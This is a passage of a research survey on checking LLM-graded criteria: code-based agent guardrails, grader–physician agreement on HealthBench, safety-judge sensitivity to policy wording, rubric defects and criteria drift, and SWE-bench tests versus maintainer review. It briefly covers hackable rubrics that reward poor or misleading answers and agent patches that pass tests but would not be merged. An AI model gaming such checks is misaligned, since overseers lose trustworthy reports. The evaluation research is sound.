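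| Model | LLM guardrail, tasks completed (%) | VeriGuard, tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

VeriGuard's advantage over the guardrail may have little to do with code. Its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash come from a set-up that tells the agent which rule it broke, lets it make a new plan, and stops any tool call that still breaks the rule. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, task completion fell to 38.1 per cent, slightly below the guardrail's. A fair comparison would need the guardrail to respond to violations in the same way. The formal proof also didn't measurably reduce the success rate of attacks, because earlier stages had already brought it to zero.

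Results on access control are mixed. With GPT-4o, VeriGuard classified every request correctly on a hospital database benchmark, while AGrail, which uses a language model to check compliance and stores earlier checks, classified 97.8 per cent correctly. On a benchmark of web tasks, AGrail scored higher, with 98.4 per cent against VeriGuard's 95.1.

The case for code therefore rests less on accuracy than on what people can do with explicit rules. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, they can trace a refusal to the rule that caused it and analyse the rules before deployment. They can also narrow what the rules allow without accidentally permitting something new, which revising a prompt can't guarantee.

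Like the verifiers in RLR³, VeriGuard's code still depends on a model to extract the values it checks. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in about 14,600 tool calls, but a tool call states its values in a fixed format. It is harder for a model to work out from a conversation why a customer wants a refund.

Baracaldo recommends using code to check precise rules and a model to check vague ones, much as Peng and colleagues did in training. Code can guarantee that an agent follows a precise rule, such as a restriction on database access, whereas an instruction in the agent's prompt cannot. A rule against flattering users into false beliefs has no precise definition, so a model-based method is the best available, even though it cannot guarantee compliance. Some policies call for both methods. A policy against hateful speech, for example, can combine a word list with a model trained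 to detect hateful speech that uses none of the listed words.

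## How can one tell whether a check is faithful to its criterion?

A check can match its specification exactly and still misapply the criterion it was written for. The most direct way to test for this is to compare the check's verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same answers. Endres and colleagues tested assertions about code in a similar way, requiring a good assertion to accept correct programs and reject faulty ones. A soft criterion has no reference program, so expert verdicts serve as the reference.

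Suppose the criterion is that an answer explains medical advice in words a patient would understand. Experts mark 200 answers and accept 120. The check passes 130, and 105 answers are in both groups. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Experts accept | Experts reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 105 | 25 | 130 |
| Check fails | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

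The check and the experts agree on 160 of the 200 answers, or 80 per cent: both accept 105 and both reject 55. The check passes 25 of the 80 answers that the experts reject, a false-accept rate of 31 per cent. It fails 15 of the 120 answers that the experts accept, a false-reject rate of 12.5 per cent.

Some of the agreement would occur by chance. The experts accept 60 per cent of the answers and the check passes 65 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.60 × 0.65 = 39 per cent of the answers and no to 0.40 × 0.35 = 14 per cent, making 53 per cent in all. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the most it could:

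kappa = (0.80 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.57

The 80 per cent figure does not distinguish false accepts from false rejects. At the same level of agreement with the experts, a check would pass half of the bad answers if all 40 errors were false accepts, and none of them if all 40 were false rejects.

Agreement also depends on the sample. If the experts accepted 90 per cent of the answers instead of 60, a check with the original error rates would agree with them 86 per cent of the time, but its kappa would fall to 0.41. A check that passed everything would agree 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0. The original false-accept rate is based on only 80 bad answers, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 42 per cent. A good model gives few bad answers, so a tester may have to add some, as Yu and colleagues did in their audits.

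### HealthBench's grader and the physicians

OpenAI made this kind of comparison for HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 decides whether answers meet the physicians' criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 34 widely used criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether a given answer met a given criterion.

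The physicians marked the criterion as met 77 per cent of the time, so a grader that always returned "met" would have agreed with them that often. OpenAI reported macro F1, which, as *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains, gives "met" and "not met" equal importance. The F1 score for each verdict is twice the number of agreements on that verdict, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of disagreements. In the table above, F1 is 210 ÷ 250 = 0.84 for passes and 110 ÷ 150 = 0.73 for fails, and macro F1 is their average, 0.79. On HealthBench, the grader that always returned "met" would score about 0.44.

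As a grader, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55 to 75 per cent, the same range as physicians' agreement with one another. Matching that range is a modest standard, because physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of the cases.

*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with an open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698 against the physicians' 0.672. This doesn't show that the model has better medical judgment, because individual verdicts vary and a grader that follows the majority view can match individual physicians better than they match each other. Two graders with similar F1 scores also aren't necessarily interchangeable. *MeditronFO*'s grader gave the same model a score 6.4 points below OpenAI's published result on the widely used criteria, but a higher score on the full benchmark, even when the model reasoned less before answering.

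Small disagreements over individual criteria can also add up to a larger difference in the total score. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the two physicians who judged each answer agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.512. Their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of 1. A grader's score could differ from one physician's by that much and still be as close as a second physician's score would be on average.

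Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the disagreement and found that differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria explained 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably not help much. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good or bad answers and to disagree on borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Supplying the missing context might therefore help, although missing context and ambiguous phrasing together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

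The choice of human graders also matters. Tkachenko and colleagues compared the judge they used for Rubricon, GPT-5 mini, with experts on more than 3,400 pairs of answers and criteria from finance, consulting and physics, and found a kappa of 0.581. The judge's verdicts were consistent on 97.2 per cent of criteria over eight runs, so averaging repeated runs would not remove most of its disagreements with the experts. On a subset of 367 criteria, people without the relevant expertise reached a kappa of only 0.281 with the experts, compared with 0.455 for the judge, so their verdicts would have been a poor standard for testing it.

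*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids several of these problems. Three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics judged 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's, and their majority vote became the reference. The rule for accepting the grader is weaker than the rest of the design, because a grader can pass if the confidence interval around its score includes the physicians' average score. A smaller sample widens that interval, so it would make a poor grader easier to accept.

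### Do the criteria cover what matters?

Agreement on individual criteria cannot show whether the rubric has content validity, because an important criterion may be missing.

The psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure in 1975. A panel of *N* experts says whether each item is essential, and if *n* of them say yes,

content validity ratio = (*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the reviewers call the item essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Suppose ten pharmacists review the rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. If nine call the bleeding warning essential, its ratio is (9 − 5) ÷ 5 = 0.8. If four call plain language essential, its ratio is −0.2. Small panels give unreliable results. If five people answered at random, at least four of them would call a given item essential 19 per cent of the time.

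The pharmacists on the panel rate only the items on the list, so if the rubric left out the bleeding warning, their ratings would not show the omission. To find missing items, a tester can ask the pharmacists for their own list before showing them the rubric, or compare the rubric with one that an expert wrote independently.

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, turned the second approach into measurements. They measured the share of the expert's criteria that have no match in the generated rubric, and the share of generated criteria that have no match in the expert's. If two of an expert's eight criteria and three of a model's ten are unmatched, the model has missed 25 per cent of the expert's criteria, and 30 per cent of its own are additions. A third measure counts near-duplicates. On medical and research questions, the open model Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics that matched the human ones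 poorly when given only the question, and did better when also given human rubrics for similar questions. Dhole and Agichtein call the unmatched additions hallucinations, but some could be sound criteria that the expert overlooked.

### Changing the words but not the meaning

The wording of a criterion, as well as its meaning, may affect an LLM judge's verdict. Researchers check for this with an invariance test, in which they reword the criterion without changing what it requires and run the judge again on the same material.

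Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a written safety policy changes the verdicts of four LLM judges, which read the policy and a record of an AI agent's actions and label the behaviour safe or unsafe. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced "must not" with "is prohibited from", and others moved the exceptions to the front. Three people confirmed that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning. The rewrites changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, after subtracting the rate at which the judges changed their verdict on an identical prompt. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect for three of the four judges.

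A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test. Weng and colleagues therefore also swapped a strict policy for a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The swap changed 32 to 71 per cent of them, almost all from unsafe to safe. The paper's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength" is hard to reconcile with these figures, which show a much larger response to the change in strictness.

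It is more troubling that 18 to 43 per cent of the verdicts that changed after harmless rewrites of the policy were on clear cases, where strict and lenient human labels agreed. The overall rate of changes is probably lower in ordinary use, because the researchers filled half of their main sample with ambiguous cases, which make up about a tenth of the source benchmark. A larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than after a simple rerun, which suggests randomness more than sensitivity to wording. Still, 31 per cent of its changes were on clear cases.

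How a prompt describes the judge can also affect its verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the judge labeled more responses harmful when prompts called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when they called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study relied on one main judge, and the prompts also differed in some other words.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) documents the opposite fault. The researchers gave judges altered definitions of safety and changed the correct labels to match. Most judges failed to adapt, and their accuracy fell sharply. Such a judge might do well on a rewording test only because it ignores the definition, so a tester needs to try both rewordings and changes in meaning.

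### Ranking answers as an expert's rubric would

Two rubrics can use different criteria and still rank answers similarly. To test Rubricon for this kind of agreement, Tkachenko and colleagues collected one answer to each task from each of eight models that had played no part in writing the rubric. GPT-5 mini scored the answers with the generated rubric and again with an expert's, and the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

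Scores from Rubricon's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.428 with scores from expert rubrics, 9 per cent higher than the next best method's 0.393. At that level, the generated and expert rubrics put roughly two-thirds of pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Without a similar figure for rubrics by two different experts, it is hard to say how much better a generated rubric could do. On RubricBench's deliberately difficult pairs, Rubricon picked the answer people preferred in 59.8 per cent of cases, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly.

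With eight answers per task, a few criteria can change the correlation with the physicians' rubric a lot. In one task, the user asked what to do for a friend whose throat was swelling after eating peanuts. The correlation started at 0.613 and fell to 0.420 when Rubricon added four criteria. It rose to 0.925 after Rubricon removed several criteria that weak or evasive answers could meet, such as the criterion that the answer not reassure the user that home care would be enough. An average over hundreds of tasks is much more reliable than the figure for any one task.

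A ranking test also does not detect errors in the level of the scores. If a rubric scored every answer 0.2 too high, the order would stay the same, but more bad answers would clear a fixed pass mark. Scoring answers that experts consider good can expose such errors. When Tkachenko and colleagues scored HealthBench's physician-written answers, the answers did not score well under the physicians' own rubrics. Either the answers were weaker than expected or the rubrics required more than a physician would normally write. The researchers treated the answers as examples instead of as a standard, and they recommend that experts always review generated rubrics.

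### Looking for known defects

Reviewers can also inspect the rubric itself. In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to criticise 85 rubrics, human-written and synthetic, from five sources. GPT-5.2 grouped the first criticisms into draft categories, and the experts revised these over four rounds until they found no new failure modes. The final list has eight. The last two columns of the table give the share of rubrics with each failure mode.

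| Failure mode | What is wrong | Human-written (%) | Synthetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Words such as "clear" have no explanation or example | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Non-atomic | One item combines several requirements | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | The grader must verify facts without an answer key or method | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| Misaligned or rigid | An item tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2 | 20.0 |
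| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Hackable | A poor answer can easily earn full marks | 0.0 | 13.3 |
| Low signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Redundant | Two items reward the same thing | 26.3 | 23.3 |

The percentages appear to come from only 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, so small differences mean little. The larger differences suggest that human-written rubrics tend to be too strict and synthetic ones too vague. Nearly half of the human-written rubrics also left out a requirement, which is a reason not to treat an expert's list as complete when measuring what a model missed or added.

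The experts agreed on 87 per cent of the labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Qi and colleagues also found that rubrics that led a judge to disagree with human preferences had 3.66 defects on average, compared with 3.15 for the others. The relationship is real but weak (a correlation of 0.16), so the number of defects is a poor predictor of whether a particular rubric will work.

Automatic detection of rubric defects was uneven. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.861 for subjective wording, the paper's best result. But if about three-quarters of the test rubrics had this defect, as in the table, calling every rubric subjective would score about 0.85. GPT-5.2's F1 for hackable rubrics was zero. Few rubrics had that defect, but it is important to catch before training a model on a rubric.

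A later version of *RIFT* deliberately added one of eight defects to each expert-written rubric and tested whether the defect could be identified. A simple classifier using 17 measurements of the rubric, including Lawshe's ratio, was right 75 per cent of the time. An LLM that read the rubric was right 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. Real rubrics often have several, subtler defects.

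Merging several criteria into one item made the rubric worse but raised the average relevance of its items, because the merged item touched on more of the task. A system that wrote rubrics to maximise average relevance would therefore learn to merge criteria.

The later version adds badly chosen weights as a failure mode. Sixteen of the 17 measurements did not change when the researchers moved weight from essential to minor criteria, because the wording stayed the same. The fault also occurs in unaltered rubrics. In 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts, the weights tended to give more credit for criteria that a panel rated less essential.

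### When the criterion moves

All these tests assume that the experts know what they want before they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often work out what they want while grading.

EvalGen is a tool that helps developers create checks for a prompt they plan to run many times. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. The developer also chooses whether a program or an LLM judge should check each criterion. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks per criterion while the developer gives a thumbs up or thumbs down to a sample of outputs. EvalGen uses these grades to measure how many bad outputs each candidate catches and how many good ones it rejects. For each criterion, it keeps the best candidate, provided the false-reject rate stays under a limit. A report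 card then shows how well the chosen checks match the developer's grades.

EvalGen uses a single thumbs up or down for each output, which saves time but gives less precise evidence about each criterion. It treats a thumbs up as meaning that the output meets every criterion, and a thumbs down doesn't show which one the output failed.

The researchers first tested the selection method on two tasks: extracting details from 84 transcripts of medical calls and writing descriptions of 100 products. They graded all the outputs beforehand. EvalGen used only 16 of these grades per task, while SPADE, an automatic system, had all of them. For the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad outputs, and SPADE's nine caught 49 per cent. Both sets rejected 39 per cent of the good outputs. On the medical task, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs and rejected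 a tenth of the good ones. Choosing the criteria by hand gave a shorter list and, on one task, a better one, but neither set of checks was accurate enough to use alone.

Nine industry practitioners who had built products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The suggested task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. Seven participants started by choosing criteria, usually from GPT-4's suggestions, and two graded some outputs first. Participants rated how well the checks matched their grades on a scale from 1 to 7, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

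The low ratings came partly from the participants' uncertainty about their own standards. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had given a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

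Two participants interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the output to leave Nike out, while the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both received the same program, which looked for the hash character and matched only the second participant's grades. More grading could not fix this, because none of the candidate programs tested the first participant's meaning.

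Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since new outputs keep raising new questions. They compare revising the criteria to how courts refine the law as cases arrive and how teachers adjust a marking scheme as they read students' work.

If the criterion changes, a check can be faithful only to a particular version of it, and the agreement figures can change too. Suppose the experts who marked the 200 answers get used to jargon and decide to accept 10 of the 25 answers that had been false accepts. Agreement rises from 80 to 85 per cent and the false-accept rate falls from 31 to 21 per cent, though nobody has improved the check. To avoid this, a tester can settle the criterion's wording on one set of answers, have the experts regrade that set, and then measure agreement on new answers without changing the wording.

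Choosing a version also means deciding which changes to keep. Fixing the hashtag problem would resolve an ambiguity in the original rule, whereas changing "all" proper nouns to "most" lowered the standard to fit what the model was producing.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that some drift is a reaction to the particular outputs people see. Domain experts, lay users and five language models wrote criteria for tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an output. As in the EvalGen study, their criteria changed, and the later ones converged on features of the output. For example, if a sample meal plan lists calories, people may start to require them, even though a good plan could omit them.

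Experts also responded to errors in the outputs, and lay users responded to gaps, but the language models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that a model revising the criteria on its own may build a bad answer's faults into them. Writing some criteria before seeing any outputs, and testing later additions on a different model's outputs, would help show whether an added criterion is a real requirement or only reflects the sampled outputs.

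### Repairing a checklist through disagreement

Disagreement between people and models can also show which checklist items need rewriting. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) uses GRoLTS, a list of 21 yes-or-no questions about how well a paper reports a statistical study that groups people by how they change over time. Experts had already applied the list to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder. Five language models answered the same questions using passages retrieved from each paper.

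The language models' average accuracy ranged from about 10 per cent on one question to nearly 100 per cent on others. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so 10 per cent suggests that the models consistently read the question differently from the experts. That question asked whether the paper included plots for each statistical model. The language models tended to say yes if they found one plot, while the experts required a plot for every statistical model.

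The researchers dealt with such questions in several ways. One question asked whether a paper gave the size of every class in every statistical model it tested, and they split it into a question about the final model and another about all the models. They added examples to a vague question about the distribution of the variables and dropped four questions, including the one about plots. Eight experts commented on the changes.

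The table compares each model with the experts on the PTSD papers, before and after the revision. Kappa measures agreement on individual questions, and the rank correlation measures agreement on which papers scored higher overall.

| Model | Kappa before | Kappa after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
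| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 for the five models and the human. On papers about school achievement and teenage delinquency, which were not used in the revision, the models' kappas with the human ratings ranged from 0.41 to 0.72. This suggests that the new wording works on other topics, although the old wording was not tested on those papers.

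The gains on the PTSD papers come partly from dropping the questions with the most disagreement, which raises average agreement even if the other questions stay the same. Van der Kuil and colleagues also matched the experts' old answers to the new questions where possible, instead of asking the experts to grade again. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from that matching.

GPT-5 mini had the largest gain in kappa, but its ranking of the papers moved further from the experts'. A few errors on questions that separate good papers from bad ones can affect the ranking more than many correct answers on questions that nearly every paper passes. Neither measure reflects what was lost by dropping questions. If readers need a plot for every model to judge a study, the revised checklist is easier to apply consistently but omits something that matters.

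## What is lost in the conversion?

When van der Kuil and colleagues dropped the question about plots, they knew what their checklist no longer covered. Other losses are harder to see. A checklist may omit an important requirement, or its criteria may each be sound but together fail to capture the judgement they replaced.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged about 58 per cent of the difficult pairs of answers in RubricBench with its own rubrics and 85 per cent with human ones. Zhang and colleagues compared generated rubrics with the human ones item by item. Five methods of writing rubrics, including TICK and CheckEval, recovered between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 per cent of the criteria these methods produced matched no human criterion.

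In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database with a different query language, and wants it "to handle all the cases". Handling every case is unrealistic, so the human rubric requires the answer to say so, define which queries it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a condition to meet, and also requires a particular parsing library and design pattern that the user never mentioned. One answer gives a partial converter but claims that it covers everything, while the other explains the problem and handles a defined subset of queries. The generated rubric ranks the misleading first answer above the honest second one, which reverses the human rubric's ranking.

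Nothing in the request hints at the missing criterion, so only someone who knows that the request is unrealistic would think to include it. This weakness is worse when the right response is a refusal. On the safety pairs, most judges using generated rubrics were right 25 to 39 per cent of the time, well below chance, compared with about 90 per cent with human rubrics. Given a request for a lurid description of a real singer's headless body, a model wrote criteria that rewarded sensory detail, while the human rubric called for a polite refusal.

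The choice of pairs probably widens the gap. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if it met any of three conditions: the request combined several requirements, the worse answer looked more impressive, or judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors when evaluating it. Selecting pairs that models judge badly lowers the scores of models working alone, but has much less effect on judges with a human rubric. In Zhou and Tan's less selective test, TICK with GPT-5 as the judge scored the preferred answer higher in 75 of 100 pairs. On RubricBench, TICK with DeepSeek-V3.2 was right on about 50 per cent of pairs. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, but the 27-point gap is best read as the loss on hard requests rather than typical ones.

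The recovery figures also need careful interpretation. A generated criterion matched a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers, so a sensible but slightly broader criterion counted as a miss. Two annotators drafted each human rubric independently, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of one annotator's criteria the other also wrote. Without that figure, it is hard to say how far below human performance a 54 per cent recovery rate is.

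People also judged less accurately with the generated rubrics. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92 per cent of the time with human rubrics and 61 per cent with Gemini's. Generating more criteria did not help. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 75.4 per cent of pairs with two randomly chosen human criteria, but stayed at about 57 per cent even when it sampled up to 32 of its own.

A little human input therefore helps a lot. CheckEval, which starts from dimensions that people choose, recovered more of the human criteria than the other four methods. But Qi and colleagues found that human lists have gaps too.

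### Judgement of the whole

Adding criteria does not help if the quality of a piece of work depends on more than its separate parts. The education researcher D. Royce Sadler argued in 2009 that criteria set in advance cannot determine a grade. Experienced graders recognise qualities they could not have listed beforehand, and their marks on separate criteria do not always add up to their overall judgement. For example, a legal memo could cover every point on a list and still bury the one that decides the case. The criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed fits this argument, since their participants discovered some of their own standards only by grading.

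*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using 51 lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial legal practice. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels, following instructions to produce intermediate, good or excellent work on six qualities, such as precision, completeness and nuance. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one output from each level with an expert-written rubric. On others, the lawyer chose the better output in each pair. Yang and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

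| | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Single comparisons that match the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement. Yang and colleagues calculated them by pooling all the lawyers' judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels, which turns a modest tendency into a much more reliable result. If 17 lawyers, about the average number here, compare two levels and each is independently right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. Adding lawyers would not help the rubric in the same way if its criteria miss what separates the levels.

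Length explains much of the advantage of pairwise choices. The output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. In a follow-up, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one, then asked 12 of the lawyers to choose again. Over 300 pairs, the share choosing the excellent output fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, the rate without a length effect is the midpoint, 57.0 per cent. That is not far above the 54.2 per cent for rubric scores, though the researchers did not correct those scores for length. The follow-up cannot show that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal analysis may be better because it covers more.

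The most senior lawyers benefited least from choosing freely, when they should have benefited most if rubrics lose expertise that lawyers cannot put into words. The results therefore also fit poorly with that explanation. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice matched the intended order in 74 per cent of their free choices and 56 per cent of their rubric comparisons. For those with at least 20 years, the figures were 56 and 51 per cent. The senior lawyers may have had a different idea of excellent work from the one in the prompt.

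*SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, raises two further objections. The first is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat, and a rubric is meant to capture those differences. The second is that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues tested part of the first objection with outputs that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4 matched the intended order in 58 per cent of comparisons when choosing between outputs and in 45 per cent when using the rubric, but no lawyers judged these mixed outputs.

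Combining a rubric's points into a total can also hide differences that the individual criteria detect. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the average points for meeting criteria rose with intended quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the totals were almost flat at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate work in 83 per cent of tasks, compared with 37 per cent with them. But the deductions were for faults such as invented or irrelevant material, and the longer outputs may have contained more of these. If so, the deductions were justified, and the intended order is a poor standard. For the lawyers' own rubric scores, removing the deductions made little difference.

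*JudgmentBench* is therefore weaker evidence for Sadler's argument than the correlations of 0.15 and 0.91 suggest. It does show that experts can write detailed rubrics whose totals barely track a difference in quality that other experts notice. But a pairwise choice gives no reason that anyone can inspect or dispute. The two methods can also be combined. *SoK* cites a study of US law exams in which a judge that compared answers using the rubric did as well as ordinary rubric grading.

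### Differences among the best answers

In about three-quarters of the lawyers' criterion-by-criterion comparisons, both outputs earned the same number of points. A criterion cannot distinguish between two answers that both meet it, and better answers are likely to meet more of the same criteria.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why this matters for training. When reinforcement learning includes a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour, its ideal result is

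new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward ÷ *β*)

where a smaller *β* allows more change. Because the reward is in the exponent, the trained model gives mostly answers with the highest rewards, so mistakes in ranking those answers do the most damage.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give four answers with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, and *β* is 0.1. If the rewards equal the true qualities, training raises the average quality from 0.60 to 0.97, and the model gives the best answer 88 per cent of the time. If the check swaps the rewards of the two worst answers, the average is still 0.97, because the model hardly ever gives either. If the check instead swaps the rewards of the two best answers, the average falls to 0.82.

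The researchers then measured how well rubrics rank strong answers. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 prompts and chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers used its choices as the standard. The rubrics' rankings matched those choices in 66.2 per cent of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3 per cent of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted every tie as an error, so the lower figure does not mean that the rubrics favoured worse answers.

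GPT-4.1's rubrics failed to reproduce many of GPT-4.1's own preferences, so this experiment, unlike RubricBench, involves no disagreement between people and a model. Some of the failures may reflect unstable preferences, since two strong answers are hard to rank even without a rubric. The paper does not report how often GPT-4.1 makes the same choice when asked again.

*Chasing the Tail* remedies this by showing GPT-4.1 the two answers that score highest under the current rubric and asking it to write criteria that distinguish them. In one medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 compared four pairs of strong answers, agreement on the stronger model's answers rose from 40.3 to 49.2 per cent.

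Refining the rubrics also improved training. A model trained on medical prompts with the original rubrics beat a stronger reference model in 21.7 per cent of comparisons. Using rubrics refined on four pairs of varied, strong answers raised the win rate to 34.4 per cent and the HealthBench score from 0.300 to 0.351. The HealthBench gain is better evidence of a real improvement, because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, while GPT-4.1 judged the comparisons.

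This method can recover a requirement nobody anticipated, as long as one of the answers meets it. It also needs better answers than the model in training usually gives, so the researchers got them from stronger models. Even with these answers, the refined rubrics failed to reproduce GPT-4.1's preference in about half of the strong pairs.

### What tests omit and what they wrongly demand

Programming should suffer less from these problems, because a test runs the code and gives a definite result. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects. The agent receives the project's code and an issue description, then writes a patch. One set of tests checks that the patch fixes the issue, and another checks that existing features still work.

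Software maintainers ask for more than passing tests before they merge a patch into the main version of the code. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for 18 larger tasks. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR also looked for faults that would block a merge, such as inadequate tests, missing documentation and code that is hard to maintain, and concluded that test results overestimated the agent's abilities.

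For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and 47 human patches that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted 68 per cent of the human patches, and METR used this rate to adjust for inconsistency among reviewers. For example, if maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent.

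Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers found that others did not fix the issue or broke something else, so the tests had also missed plain functional errors.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. But these points concern the models' ability and do not make the tests a better measure of what maintainers accept.

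Tests can also be too demanding. Developers usually write them to confirm one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that is just as good. For example, a test might require an error message with exact wording that isn't in the issue. According to Useful Machines, a site about AI products, OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them.

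That percentage applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark if the rest are sound. The research group Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5 to 10 per cent for the whole benchmark, partly because maintainers had merged a fix for every issue in it.

METR also found few wrongly rejected patches. Its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19 per cent. METR and OpenAI also counted different things, because a faulty test would appear in METR's count only if someone had submitted a valid patch that it rejected.

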